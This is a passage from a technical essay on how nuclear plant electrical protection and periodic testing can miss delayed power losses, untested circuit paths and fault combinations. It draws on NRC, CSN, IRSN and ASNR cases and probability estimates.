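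This reasoning depends on the two events being independent. The staff allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance that the accident itself would bring down the grid, but they assumed the grid would fail at the moment of the accident, a case plants were designed for. They treated any later loss of the grid as random.

The flaw at Surry led the NRC to re-examine the issue. After discussions with groups of reactor owners, it warned in Information Notice 93-17 (March 1993) that other plants might have the same problem. The NRC had normally required plants to analyse only the case in which the events happened simultaneously.

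An industry group objected that the notice implied costly new requirements on a matter that Issue 17 had settled. In its March 1994 revision, the NRC made clear that the notice required no action but maintained that a power loss caused by the accident was a separate concern from the random power loss covered by Issue 17.

The accident can cause a power loss in several ways. Grid voltage can sag when the reactor shuts down. Many plants also run their own equipment from their main generator and have to switch that equipment to the grid when the generator stops. If this transfer fails, the safety buses lose their supply even though the grid is working. Starting the emergency pumps adds load to whatever supply remains.

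Serious losses of coolant are too rare to provide statistics, so Martinez-Guridi and colleagues instead counted how often a power loss followed an automatic reactor shutdown or a start of the emergency cooling pumps between 1984 and 1993. They found ten cases in 2,617 shutdowns and two in 118 pump starts. Most of the ten cases after shutdowns involved trouble switching the buses, and only one involved a loss of the grid itself.

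From these counts they estimated that a loss of coolant would lead to a power loss 1.4 percent of the time at pressurised-water reactors and 6 percent at boiling-water reactors. The chance of an unrelated power loss within 24 hours was about 0.02 percent, 70 to 300 times lower.

These estimates rest on little data. Almost all of the 6 percent comes from one event, at the River Bend plant in Louisiana, among 18 pump starts, and the pumps may not have caused it. The 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.45 to 25 percent. One of the twelve cases turned out to involve no loss of grid power. Even so, the low end of each range is more than ten times the random figure, so the case against independence seems sound.

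Of the eleven events the team could time, eight came within about a minute of the shutdown or pump start, and the latest came after 15 minutes, though most of these times are estimates. Some delay is expected because the main generator often stays connected for some seconds after the reactor shuts down, and the undervoltage relays add their own delay. The team concluded that a truly simultaneous power loss, which plants had been designed for, was several orders of magnitude less likely than a delayed one.

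Using the team's pipe-break frequencies for pressurised-water reactors, a break followed by a power loss would occur about once in 29,000 years of operation. This isn't directly comparable with the figure of once in 500 million years, which also includes the failure of the diesels, but it shows that much of the reassurance came from treating the power loss as unrelated to the break.

### The risk at different plants

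In the NRC's *Issue 171*, staff first estimated that the accident-caused sequence added between 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 5.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year to the frequency of core damage. The upper figure would mean one damaged core about every 180 years at a single reactor. The staff gave the issue high priority in June 1995.

The range came from rough assumptions. The staff let the chance of a power loss after an accident vary from 0.1 to 30 percent. They based the upper limit on a finding that 37 percent of power losses originating within plants had been total. That figure describes how severe such losses are and is weak evidence of how often an accident causes one. The staff also assumed that the diesel would connect to motors still turning and that this would destroy the emergency cooling half the time. A reassessment that October lowered the estimates by up to a factor of 100.

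The Brookhaven team then modelled eight combinations of plant features. The table gives the estimated number of core-damage events per million years of operation for four of them.

| How the emergency pumps start on the grid | What happens when the grid fails | Pressurised-water reactor | Boiling-water reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| In turn | The plant sheds them and restarts them in turn | 2.8 | 0.61 |
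| In turn | The diesel connects at once to all the running pumps | 25 | 6.5 |
| All at once | The plant sheds them and restarts them in turn | 14 | 2.7 |
| All at once | The diesel connects at once to all the running pumps | 120 | 31 |

For comparison, existing studies estimated the core-damage risk from all internal causes at 57 per million years at Sequoyah and 4.5 at Peach Bottom, the two plants whose data the team used. The risk from the worst combination alone would therefore have exceeded the previous total estimate for either reactor type. Boiling-water reactors do better mainly because many have steam-driven cooling pumps, which keep working without the electrical supply.

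Load shedding makes a large difference in both halves of the table. The benefit of starting the pumps in turn on the grid is less certain, because most of the roughly fivefold difference between the two methods comes from an assumption. The team assumed that plants starting all the pumps at once were about four times as likely to lose grid power, based on the upper end of the statistical range and on engineering judgement.

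Many other inputs were also judgements. The team had no failure data for sequencer lockup, for example, and set its probability at 10 percent. But diesel overload and pump breaker lockout dominated the results, so those are the faults to eliminate first.

Operators could do little to help after a medium or large break. The team estimated that clearing a breaker lockout would take 40 minutes: 15 to reach the equipment, 20 to reset an unfamiliar circuit and 5 to restart the pumps. A typical large break would uncover the core in about 2 minutes and a medium one in about 16. A small break would take about three hours, which would leave operators enough time.

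The team also reviewed the risk studies that owners of 20 plants had submitted to the NRC. These studies generally did not model the sequence, and most did not describe the electrical protection well enough to show whether a plant was vulnerable.

### Why the NRC dropped the issue

The NRC closed Issue 171 with no new requirements, explaining that the later studies showed the sequence added far less risk than the staff had first expected. That explanation is incomplete, because the Brookhaven estimates for some plant designs were still high enough to justify the issue's original priority.

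*Reprioritization and Proposed Resolution of Generic Safety Issue-171* (1998), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the independent experts who advise the NRC, describes how NRC staff looked for plants that matched the high-risk designs. The staff telephoned a limited number of plants and read the safety reports of 20, and found adequate load shedding or sequencing in each group.

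The committee agreed that the NRC should drop the issue, but it was "disappointed with the quality of the assessments performed by the staff." It wanted the NRC to make sure that no plant had a high-risk electrical design. This was reasonable, since the NRC had counted 108 affected plants in 1995. The Brookhaven team had also found that most of the plant documents it read, including safety reports, did not make clear whether a plant could shed its loads in this sequence, so reading such reports may have been a weak check.

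Martinez-Guridi, Samanta and colleagues wrote in *LOCA with Consequential or Delayed LOOP* (2000) that plants with adequate load shedding and sequencing would incur only minimal added risk. They knew of no single design vulnerable to every fault they modelled. Neither finding shows that every plant had adequate equipment.

The committee also left open whether some plants' undervoltage protection was badly implemented or out of date. Events at Salem and Palo Verde had raised that possibility, and the Brookhaven study had not specifically covered voltage that is low but not lost.

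EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, examined that question in *The Probability and Consequences of Double Sequencing Nuclear Power Plant Safety Loads* (2003). Shutting down a reactor might lower the grid voltage by 4 to 5 percent, and starting the emergency pumps might lower the bus voltage by about as much. Plants allow for both drops. Double sequencing becomes likely only if the grid is already under strain, and EPRI argued that a serious pipe break would rarely happen at such a time. It also found that large emergency pumps reach full speed quickly and tolerate repeated starts, although some heavy fans might not.

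EPRI concluded that double sequencing delays the water by "only several seconds" and has an insignificant effect on core damage. This is hard to reconcile with the delay of more than half a minute at Palo Verde. The two delays may be measured from different moments, since the standard accident analysis already allows time for a diesel to start. Relay settings also differ between plants, and 35 seconds is a long delay.

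EPRI's argument about strained grids is stronger than the one in Issue 17, because a pipe break does not cause grid strain that precedes it. But EPRI acknowledged that no plant is completely immune to double sequencing and that there was little or no operating experience with it. The low probability is therefore a product of estimates, and an owner would still need to check the relay settings and grid voltage at each plant.

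### Voltage dips that add up

A timer that times each disturbance separately can miss a series of them, so some equipment counts disturbances instead. In Virginia on 10 July 2024, this counting caused many data centres to disconnect from the grid at the same time. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, described the event in a January 2025 incident review.

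A surge arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Line protection disconnects a faulty line and reconnects it after a pause, since many faults, such as those from lightning, clear by themselves. This fault persisted, so each attempt to reconnect the line caused another dip in voltage, for a total of six dips in 82 seconds.

A data centre's uninterruptible power supplies normally return its computers to the grid after a short voltage dip, but some in Virginia also counted the dips. After three within a minute, they moved the computers to backup power and kept them there until someone reconnected them by hand. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, and its frequency and voltage rose.

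Each form of protection was reasonable by itself, since reconnecting a line usually restores it and repeated dips are a fair sign of an unreliable supply. But the line protection produced the pattern of dips that the power supplies were set to detect, and because many sites had similar settings, a local precaution disturbed the whole grid. Revealing the problem would have taken a test with at least three dips within a minute and a model of many sites responding at once.

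### A brief delay treated as a fault

The opposite error is to set the timer below the lower limit of its window. On 22 January 2026, an alarm went off at Unit 6 of the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant in Japan because, under a detection setting, a brief delay in control rod movement registered as a fault. The alarm was unrelated to an error involving pairs of rods at the plant five days earlier.

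A more tolerant setting would prevent such an alarm but delay detecting a truly stuck rod. To choose the setting, engineers need to know how much the movement of healthy rods varies and how soon a stuck rod would matter.

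## What periodic tests check and what they miss

The single-failure criterion in effect assumes that periodic tests have already found every fault a test can find. But plants usually test a whole protection chain at once only when the reactor is shut down for refuelling, because a full test at power could shut down the reactor or pump cold water into it. While the plant runs, staff test the chain in pieces.

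### From a single reading to the whole plant

These *surveillance tests* differ in how much of the chain they reach.

| Test | What staff simulate | What really moves | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel check | Nothing | Nothing | Whether redundant instruments agree |
| Setpoint test | A sensor signal that slowly rises or falls | One relay or one digital output | The value at which the channel trips |
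| Logic test | Channel trips in several combinations, with permissives on and off | Relays or circuit cards, with the final command blocked | Whether each combination gives the right output |
| Response-time test | A sudden change at the sensor or at the channel's input | Part of the chain, sometimes as far as the pump or valve | The time from crossing the setpoint to the finished action |
| Overlapping partial tests | The input to each section of the chain | The equipment in that section | A result for each section |
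| Integrated test | An accident signal, together with a loss of power to the bus | Breakers, diesels, sequencers and pumps | The order and time of each step, with voltage and frequency |

In a channel check, an operator reads several gauges that measure the same pressure and looks for one that disagrees. This catches a gauge that has drifted alone but misses gauges that have drifted together, because their readings still agree.

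The result of a setpoint test can depend on whether the signal is rising or falling. Spain's nuclear regulator, the CSN, recorded an example at the Ascó plant in 2012. A permissive there let certain cooling valves open once the reactor's pressure was low enough, but its channels had a hysteresis of about 2 kg/cm², meaning that they switched at different values on falling and rising pressure. The owner lowered the setpoint from 27.9 to 25.9 to meet the test requirement. How fast the signal changes can matter too, and the international standard for these tests, IEC's *Nuclear power plants* (2007), treats slow, rapid and large signal changes separately.

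A logic test checks whether the circuit produces the correct output for the input combinations that staff try. Staff block the final command during the test, so it doesn't show whether a breaker will close or a pump will turn. At newer plants, according to the NRC, automatic self-test circuits run the logic tests.

Staff often measure response time in sections and add up the results. The sum can be too low if a section is missing, or if a pump starts under easier conditions in the test than it would in an accident. For example, a pump that starts alone on grid power may reach full speed sooner than one that starts last on a loaded diesel generator.

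An integrated test removes most of these doubts. Staff simulate the accident signal but cause a real loss of voltage by opening the breakers that feed the safety bus. The diesels start, the loads disconnect from the bus, and the sequencer reconnects them. The pumps usually send water around a test loop instead of into the reactor. The test would still have missed the flaws at Duane Arnold and Surry, because it covers only one combination of faults in one order.

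### Gaps between partial tests

Partial tests can replace a complete test only if they overlap. Each test has to begin at or before the point in the circuit where the previous one ended, so that no wire or contact goes untested.

Suppose one test lowers a voltage signal and confirms that a relay's coil pulls in. Another test puts a temporary wire across the relay's contact and confirms that the diesel starts. Both pass, but nobody has checked that the coil closes the contact. If the contact has corroded, the diesel will not start on a real demand.

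The NRC warned plant owners about this in October 1988, in *Inadequate Testing of Relay Contacts in Safety-Related Logic Systems*, and had issued four more notices on similar problems by 1993. New cases kept appearing, and in January 1996 the NRC sent all owners Generic Letter 96-01, *Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits*. The letter describes what the owner of the Fermi 2 plant in Michigan found when it reviewed its procedures in 1994.

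| Gap in the tests at Fermi 2 | Fault that could have stayed hidden |
|---|---|
| No test covered the wires between the instrument circuits and the electrical circuits of certain cooling pumps | A broken wire |
| No test checked that a breaker would stay open while its bus had low voltage | An interlock that no longer prevents closing |
| Tests did not separate the several paths by which an accident signal could start a diesel | A dead path alongside a working one |
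| Tests did not distinguish a cooling-water start by the sequencer from a start on low pressure | A sequencer output that has no effect |
| Pass marks were looser than the plant's technical specifications | Equipment outside its permitted limits |

The gap involving the breaker is easy to overlook because the correct result is that nothing happens. All permissives and lockouts need tests that confirm they block an action when they should. Parallel paths instead need tests that confirm each path can trigger the action by itself. If two contacts can each start a diesel, staff have to disable one to find out whether the other works.

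The letter asked owners to compare their circuit drawings with their test procedures for reactor shutdown, diesel loading and other safety actuation. The comparison had to include parallel logic, interlocks, bypasses and inhibit circuits. The letter also told owners that after changing a circuit, they should test the changed function in full rather than rely on routine tests.

The NRC acknowledged that the untested portions were probably very small, and that it knew of no case of such a gap disabling a safety system during a real event. This is only mildly reassuring, since most of these circuits are rarely needed in real events. In most cases, the circuits worked when staff later tested them properly. The NRC still considered the gaps significant, mainly because a fault in the reactor shutdown logic could go unnoticed for a long time.

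### A block that no test position covered

A gap in a logic test hid a wiring error at both Ascó reactors for more than five years. CSN's *Acta de inspección*, the record of a November 2012 inspection, describes how it arose.

If a steam pipe breaks, falling pressure in the steam line should start safety injection. Steam pressure also falls when operators deliberately cool the plant down, so they need a way to block the low-pressure signal. A permissive called P-11 lets them block it once the pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit drops below 140.6 kg/cm². At Ascó, P-11 applied the block without operator action and also blocked the automatic closing of the steam line valves.

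The error came from two modifications. In 1999 and 2000, technicians connected a wire to a different pin from the one in the design to avoid crowding that pin. The circuit worked as intended, but they did not record the change in the controlled design documents. When the owner modified the circuit again in 2006 and 2007, the new wiring list was written as if the wire were on the pin in the design. P-11 then bypassed the part of the circuit that waited for the operator's command.

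The tester for this logic had one switch position that suppressed the blocks and another that left them active. The procedure skipped the second position for the low steam pressure signals. It had also skipped that position for some older signals that these replaced, and the omission remained until revision 17, which was in force in 2012. The owner had used this routine test as part of its checks after the second modification. The NRC's letter had warned American plants against this kind of reliance.

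Staff found the error while trying out a manual version of the test, for use when the automatic tester was unavailable. Nothing in the control room would have revealed it earlier, because the lamp that indicated a blocked signal lit up only when an operator used the block switch.

After a steam pipe breaks, pressure falls both in the steam line and in the reactor's cooling circuit. The error would matter if the reactor's pressure passed the P-11 value before the steam pressure reached its own setpoint, because the block would then arrive first. The owner calculated that this could happen only with the reactor at zero load, and only for breaks with 9 to 13 percent of the area of a complete rupture. Another signal, low reactor pressure, would then have started safety injection up to 23 seconds later, and the owner concluded that the core would have stayed within its limits. The inspectors asked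 the owner to analyze more break sizes and the opening of a turbine bypass valve.

According to the inspection record, the periodic test was meant to check that the logic worked as designed, not to check the design itself. Even so, the skipped position would have turned on a red light.

### The Iberian blackout as an unplanned test

The grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33:24 on 28 April 2025, and all seven Spanish power reactors lost their external power supply. Four were producing power, two were in cold shutdown and one was refuelling. CSN's *Informe resumen sobre los eventos y las actuaciones de las CCNN* (2026) describes only how each plant responded, and does not examine why the grid failed.

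In the four running reactors, low frequency in the supply to the coolant pumps triggered an automatic shutdown. Low voltage on the safety buses started the diesels at all the sites, and the emergency loads came back on. The protection therefore worked during a real nationwide loss of power and the disturbances that preceded it. At Almaraz II, the generator's voltage rose to 108.6 percent of normal as the frequency fell, which was milder than the surge at Forsmark.

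The Trillo plant was refuelling when it called on four diesels, and one of them, GY40, did not start. Its emergency bus stayed without power, which started another diesel, GY80, that restored the supply. The CSN judged that the failure had no effect on safety, because Trillo needed only two of the four diesels while refuelling. That judgment is fair for that day, but the fault appeared when the plant needed the diesel least. If it had occurred with the reactor at power, it would have used up redundancy that the plant required.

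At Cofrentes, a pump that removes heat from the shut-down reactor restarted while its pipework was depressurised. The pipework had lost pressure because the pump that keeps it full was out of service. There were no consequences, and the event was still under study when the regulator, the CSN, reported it. Restarting a pump into a partly empty pipe could cause the water hammer that the Brookhaven team described, though the CSN does not say that water hammer occurred.

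The blackout did not test other parts of the protection. No pipe had broken, so no plant's diesels had to power the equipment needed for an accident as well as a power loss. At Ascó II, a relief valve on the reactor's cooling circuit opened and closed again as designed. If it had stuck open, the plant would have lost coolant while the diesels were already carrying load.

Many of the electrical protections and alarms did not act either, because voltage and frequency collapsed before their timers finished. The regulator concluded that the electrical protection worked as designed, and the owners reported no malfunctions. For the devices whose timers never finished, however, the event showed only that they did not act too early, and it gave no evidence that they would act during a slower decline.

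The procedures for restoring the grid supply were written for a local loss of power, with a working grid nearby. Restoring it was harder in this case, and staff often had to repeat the switching. Trillo recovered a 220-kilovolt supply at 14:03 but lost it four times before it became stable at 20:28. In a planned test, grid power normally returns once and stays on.

### A relief valve that passed its tests

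A relief valve on one of the steam generators at Vandellós II also failed to open during the blackout. A steam generator transfers heat from the reactor's water to a separate circuit, and its relief valve can release steam to remove that heat. The other relief valves opened, so the failure had no consequences that day.

Staff then inspected and tested the valve and found nothing wrong. According to El Periódico Extremadura's *Almaraz y Vandellós II encabezaron durante 2025 las notificaciones de avisos*, the valve also showed no problem as the plant returned to power or in later periodic tests. On 1 July the owner reported that the valve had been inoperable since 28 April. Checks after that notification showed that it opened only if staff had first closed the motor-operated valve that isolates it. Staff then repaired the faulty valve.

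Closing the isolation valve presumably shields the relief valve from steam pressure. It also prevents a test from releasing steam, so it is natural to test the relief valve this way. If the periodic tests were done with the isolation valve closed, they showed only that the relief valve could open when isolated. In a real demand, the relief valve would have to open while the isolation valve was open.

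The regulator, the CSN, provisionally rated the event level 1, an anomaly, on the international scale for nuclear events, which runs from 0 to 7. Europa Press reported in February 2026 that the notification had been withdrawn with the CSN's agreement, which left the event outside the scale. The CSN's April 2026 report still lists the valve's failure to open during the blackout.

### Conditions that are easier than a real demand

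Overload relays disconnect motors that draw too much current. At Nogent 1 in France, technicians had set these relays 6 to 30 percent too low on one of the plant's two electrical trains. The error affected 11 machines on the safety switchboard, including all of that train's emergency pumps, and another 23 elsewhere. The motors could still run at the normal grid frequency of 50 hertz.

A test in January 1999 revealed the error. Staff opened the breaker to the grid at full power to check whether the reactor could keep running while supplying only itself. According to IRSN's *Retour d’expérience d’événements liés aux interventions, aux sources et distributions électriques*, the plant's frequency then settled near 52 hertz, which was normal for this test. The pumps turned faster and needed more current. For a typical centrifugal pump, power rises with roughly the cube of speed, so 4 percent more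 speed requires about 12 percent more power. The train's raw-water pumps and the pump that adds water to the reactor circuit tripped.

The equivalent pumps on the other train took over within 55 seconds because their relays were set correctly. The plant had deliberately done this kind of maintenance on the two trains at different times. IRSN credits that practice with preventing a complete loss of cooling water.

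The two technicians were experienced but had never done this job. They found the settings within tolerance but close to the upper limit, and decided to move them to the middle of the range. The procedure covered three types of electronic card that needed different adjustments. The maintenance record did not show the error because it contained only the final value, which looked correct, and the checks afterwards were not thorough enough to expose it.

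A simulated fault can also be simpler than a real one. In April 1984, a fuse failed in the supply to a battery at the Bugey 5 reactor, and the control voltage fell slowly. The reactor shut down, but the low voltage also disrupted the switch to another power source and kept one diesel's generator from producing current. The plant lost three of its four power sources. According to IRSN, the designers had considered only an abrupt loss of control voltage. A test that switches the supply off would have simulated only that kind of loss.

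### Steam valves that closed and opened again

The 2026 fault at Cofrentes affected the small solenoid valves that control the plant's eight main steam isolation valves, which close the pipes that carry steam out of the reactor building. The owner, Iberdrola, had replaced all 16 solenoid valves during the refuelling that ended in November 2025.

On 2 May 2026 the plant reported that some of the eight main valves had closed on command and then reopened. The CSN says that operators then closed them by other means. Infobae's *El CSN notifica un incidente nivel 2 que sufrió la central* (2026) reports the regulator's preliminary explanation that the shafts of the solenoid valves were probably sticking, most plausibly from a lack of lubrication, and that the faulty ones came from a single 2024 batch. The manufacturer had not yet delivered its final report.

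The CSN had provisionally rated the event level 0 in its first notice. In June it set a basic rating of 1 and raised it to 2 because a single cause could have affected all eight valves. Redundant valves gave little protection against a bad batch of parts installed in all of them during the same outage. Nogent had avoided a similar outcome by staggering the work.

The regulator and the plant differ on how staff found the fault. The regulator, CSN (2026), wrote on 4 May that it appeared when the valves were being closed manually during a planned shutdown. In June the plant, Central nuclear de Cofrentes (2026), attributed the discovery to functional tests of automatic closing. If the regulator is right, staff found the fault during an ordinary operation rather than a test designed to look for it.

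The plant also says that operators could have closed every valve manually throughout, or shut the steam lines from the control room with separate motor-operated valves. The regulator accepts that other means could have isolated the lines. But automatic closing is for accidents that develop too quickly for someone to choose another method.

Campaigners from the group Tanquem Cofrents asked why a refuelling shutdown of more than a month had not revealed the problem. Iberdrola replied, in Levante-EMV's *Iberdrola niega que la incidencia de Cofrentes fuera un accidente* (2026), that there had been no accident, that testing during a planned shutdown had found the anomaly, and that new parts had fixed it. This does not really answer the question. The regulator thinks the defect had very probably been there since the refuelling, though dry parts might move freely at first and stick later. The way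 the valves failed may also explain why it was missed, since a test that stopped recording once a valve had closed would have passed a valve that reopened moments later.

### Blackout tests on ships

Ships have a similar problem on a smaller scale. A large ship carries an emergency generator that should start automatically when the main supply fails. On the container ship *Dali*, which lost power and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore in March 2024, the emergency generator started late. It could not have run most of the ship's main systems, but according to The Maritime Executive's *IACS Finds Common Failure Modes in Emergency Generator Systems* (2026), it could have powered the rudder at low speed much sooner if it had started within the standard time.

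After the accident, American investigators asked the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members inspect and certify ships, to review how these generators start. The Tokyo MoU, an arrangement for inspecting foreign ships in Asia-Pacific ports, separately questioned the reliability of tests that use "simulated blackouts".

In a common form of simulated blackout, the crew cuts the supply to the emergency switchboard while the main generators keep running. The emergency generator starts when the switchboard loses power. But the rest of the ship still has power, so the test would not reveal that the generator depends on another circuit for its controls, fuel or ventilation. Forsmark's diesels had a hidden dependence of this kind.

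IACS members inspected about 37,000 ships and announced the results in May 2026. About 98 percent had no problems with their emergency power. Quick-closing valves, which cut off an engine's fuel in a fire, accounted for 22 percent of the deficiencies on the other 850 or so ships, control circuit boards for 16 percent and starting arrangements for 14 percent. Another 12 percent involved people and paperwork, such as crews who did not know the generator's controls or companies with no procedure for a blackout test.

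The 98 percent figure is only as reliable as the tests behind it. If inspectors used the kind of simulated blackout that the Tokyo MoU had criticised, some ships with hidden dependencies will have passed. IACS recommends that safety audits include a realistic test of the generator and of the emergency power system as a whole. It also plans to review how often to test the parts that fail most.

### What testing costs

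More realistic tests are usually harder on the equipment. French plants run each emergency diesel at about 30 percent load every two months, and at full load during each refuelling. Staff used to read the temperature of the generator's bearing after one hour in the partial-load test and after two to four hours in the full-load test. But in tests at Flamanville in 2021, the bearing took about ten hours to reach a steady temperature, so the earlier readings had been too low.

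The operator, EDF, proposed running the engine for four hours, with at least two at full load, instead of the obvious solution of running it for ten to twelve. A computer model would estimate the final temperature from readings taken during the run. In *Avis d’expertise n° 2026-00051* (2026), the French nuclear regulator, ASNR, accepts this method for the larger reactors affected and asks EDF to introduce it quickly, since the existing tests are not representative. The one condition is that after major work on a generator, staff must run the engine until the temperature has settled, because the model's estimate relies on the bearing heating up in the usual way.

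The compromise seems reasonable. It adds running time only to the refuelling test and drops the bearing check from the two-monthly tests, which could never have revealed the problem. Those tests are still good for checking whether the diesel starts, connects to its bus, and sheds and reloads its loads.

Testing can also take protection out of service. At Turkey Point, the sequencers' test mode could block a real signal. More often, the loss is brief and staff know about it. The CSN describes a test at Cofrentes during which staff declared a diesel inoperable while the reactor was at full power. This diesel supplies an emergency cooling system that has only one train, so no duplicate could take over. Staff checked that some valves were tight, restarted the engine and completed the test. The test may well have found a real weakness, but the plant was without that diesel while staff dealt with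 it.

The NRC estimated that responding to Generic Letter 96-01 would take each owner an average of 2,000 staff hours, including the review of drawings and procedures.

The most troublesome drawback of testing is that staff can leave behind an error that disables the protection they were checking, as at Nogent. Repairs can also disable protection. In March 2008, after a repair at Blayais 3 in France, staff left a valve open for about an hour to relieve pressure, although their instructions called for opening it briefly. Concentrated boric acid flowed into the safety injection lines, where it cooled and crystallised.

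A periodic test found the blockage five months later, when 60 cubic metres of water an hour reached the reactor instead of 100. Two of the three injection lines were blocked. The third had apparently been blocked too until the test pressure cleared it, so the plant may have been worse off before the test than the measured flow suggested. The owner cleaned the valves and then tested the complete injection circuit to confirm that it worked.

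## Choosing which fault combinations to test

On 17 January 2026, five days before the rod-movement alarm, a safety block failed its test as staff prepared to restart Unit 6 of the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. The block, which works only in refuelling mode, should sound an alarm and prevent the withdrawal of a second control rod when one is already out of the core. Staff withdrew one rod and selected a second, but no alarm sounded.

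At this type of reactor, one hydraulic unit serves two rods, so the block has an exception that lets staff withdraw those two together. The reactor stays safely shut down with both out. The logic therefore needs a list of each rod's permitted partner. *6号機 原子炉停止中の制御棒1本の引き抜きによる運転上の制限の逸脱について* (2026), from the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), explains the error in this list. Rod A correctly had B as its only partner, but a faulty formula had given B an extra partner, C. Anyone who withdrew B first could then select C without triggering the block.

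The Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported that the settings for 88 of about 20,000 possible pairings had been wrong since the unit began commercial operation in 1996. Staff missed the errors because they tested only a sample of pairings. Jiji Press's *TEPCO Postpones Restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa N-Reactor* (2026) says only that the settings may have been wrong since 1996.

The company did not consider the problem a serious safety issue because its procedures already forbid operators from withdrawing two unpaired rods in this mode. But the block exists for when an operator mistakenly breaks the procedure.

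### What a sample of pairs can find

The reactor has 205 control rods, which make 205 × 204 ÷ 2 = 20,910 pairs. If 88 of these pairs would reveal an error when tested, a pair chosen at random has a 0.42 percent chance of revealing one. A test of 200 random pairs would miss every error with probability (1 − 88/20,910)²⁰⁰, or about 0.43. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, staff would need to test about 710 random pairs.

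The real odds may have been worse, because the order in which the rods were selected mattered. There are 41,820 ways to pick a first rod and then a second. If each of the 88 errors appeared in only one order, 200 random tests would miss them all about 66 percent of the time, and it would take about 1,420 tests to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

Sampling was also unnecessary. After correcting the settings, TEPCO set out to check each rod against the 203 others that were not its partner, about 41,600 selections in all. According to TEPCO's *不適合情報* (2026), staff had confirmed the alarm for every rod by 00:58 on 21 January, less than 53 hours after the unit returned to compliance with its operating limits. Comparing the stored list of partners with the list of hydraulic units would have taken even less work, without moving any rods. The company did something similar for the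 rest of the unit's control system, looking for other settings that used the same kind of formula, and found no problems.

### How quickly the combinations multiply

Few systems allow such a complete check. Suppose a protection system has 20 possible faults, and that simulating one case takes ten minutes.

| What the tests cover | Number of cases | Time to run them all |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of faults | 190 | 32 hours |
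| Every set of three faults | 1,140 | 8 days |
| Every pair, with order and five time gaps | 2,090 | 15 days |
| Every set of three, with order and five time gaps | 206,340 | 4 years |
| Every possible set of faults, ignoring time | 1,048,576 | 20 years |

Each pair has 11 timed cases, because the two faults can begin together or either can come first by any of the five gaps. Counted the same way, each set of three faults has 181 cases.

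A simulator could run all the timed pairs, and faster or parallel simulation would make the triples feasible too. Testers could not run either set on a real plant, where a full integrated test usually has to wait for a refuelling shutdown, so they have to choose which combinations to test.

### Ranking combinations by likelihood

The most common approach is to test the most likely combinations first. Suppose a latent fault arises at a constant rate of λ per hour, and a test every T hours finds and removes it. If λT is small, the chance that the fault is present rises from close to zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one, so it averages about λT/2 over the interval.

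Two redundant channels can both have the fault. If staff test both at the same time, the average chance that both have failed independently is (λT)²/3. This is more than the square of λT/2, because each channel is most likely to be faulty at the same moment, just before the test. Some failures also affect both channels at once. If these make up a fraction β of each channel's failures, the chance that both channels are down is approximately:

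(λT)²/3 + βλT/2

With one failure per million hours, yearly tests and a β of 5 percent, the first term is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ and the second about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. Shared causes account for roughly nine-tenths of the total, even though they cause only one failure in twenty.

| Interval between tests | Both channels fail independently | Both fail from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
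| One month | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

Testing monthly instead of yearly makes independent double failures about 144 times less likely, but those with a shared cause only 12 times less likely. The value of β, the fraction of failures that have a shared cause, is usually estimated by judgement because double failures are rare. The exact value is less important here because, with yearly tests, shared-cause double failures are more likely than independent ones for any β above about 0.6 percent.

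Staff can also test the channels half a test interval apart. This lowers the independent term by about 38 percent. It also halves the shared term, but only if staff check the other channel immediately when they find one faulty.

Pairs of parts that have something in common, such as a manufacturer, a power supply or the technician who last adjusted them, are a reasonable starting point under the formula. The sticking valves at Cofrentes and the badly set relays at Nogent would both have been early candidates for testing.

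The formula works less well for design mistakes because it assumes that faults appear at random and that tests remove them. The wrong rod pairings had apparently been there from the start and remained after every test. The IAEA makes the same distinction for software, which fails every time the right trigger activates a latent fault. The useful probability is then the probability of the trigger, but someone who doesn't know about the fault can't identify the trigger.

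### Two lost power sources at Cattenom

People can be too quick to dismiss a coincidence, even between ordinary hardware faults. Reactor 1 at the Cattenom plant in France has a main and an auxiliary external power source, and two emergency diesels. ASNR's *Avis d'expertise n° 2026-00043 du 28 avril 2026* (2026) examines a period in 2023 when one diesel was unreliable and the auxiliary source failed.

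On 17 August, the breaker that connects the first diesel to its bus failed to close during a periodic test. Staff found no significant fault, retested the diesel and declared it available. Four days later, the breaker again failed to close. Staff operated it several more times, and it failed only once. They replaced some suspect electronic parts and again declared the diesel available.

The breaker failed a third time on 25 October, with the reactor at power. Staff then found that it failed to close only when it had been idle for a while. Grease had got into a small linkage that should have been dry, and thickened. This probably explains why the breaker mostly worked when staff tried it several times in a row, since each operation would have freed the linkage.

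Meanwhile, on 27 September, a buried cable to the auxiliary transformer had developed a fault. The protection disconnected the cable and set off several alarms. Staff inspected what they could see, wrongly decided the alarms were false, and tried to reclose the cable's breaker. This caused a detonation and damaged a second part of the cable. The auxiliary source did not return until 22 October.

For 25 days, the reactor was without one external power source and had a diesel that might not have connected. ASNR estimates that the two problems raised the risk of a core melt by more than one in a million, its threshold for classing an event as a *precursor* to an accident. It gives no exact figure, so the increase might have been only slightly above that threshold.

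The two faults had separate causes, but both lasted a long time. The breaker was unreliable for at least 69 days. If a 69-day fault and a 25-day fault occur at random times in the same year, the chance that they overlap is about one in four. Multiplying two small failure rates without considering how long each fault might last would have badly underestimated this chance.

The plant appeared to comply with its rules during the repair. Nobody knew that the diesel's breaker was still faulty, so three of the four sources counted as available under the plant's operating limits. ASNR adds that 22 days in this shutdown state with one source out would exceed the precursor level even if everything else worked. It wants EDF, the operator, to take extra precautions during such long outages, as IRSN had recommended in December 2022.

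A good precaution would be to test the remaining sources from a realistic starting condition before the planned work begins. At Cattenom, that would have meant leaving the breaker untouched for some weeks, then recording whether it closed at the first attempt.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A *fault tree* is a diagram that starts with an unwanted event and works back through its possible causes. The branches join at gates. An AND gate is true when all of its inputs are true, and an OR gate is true when at least one is.

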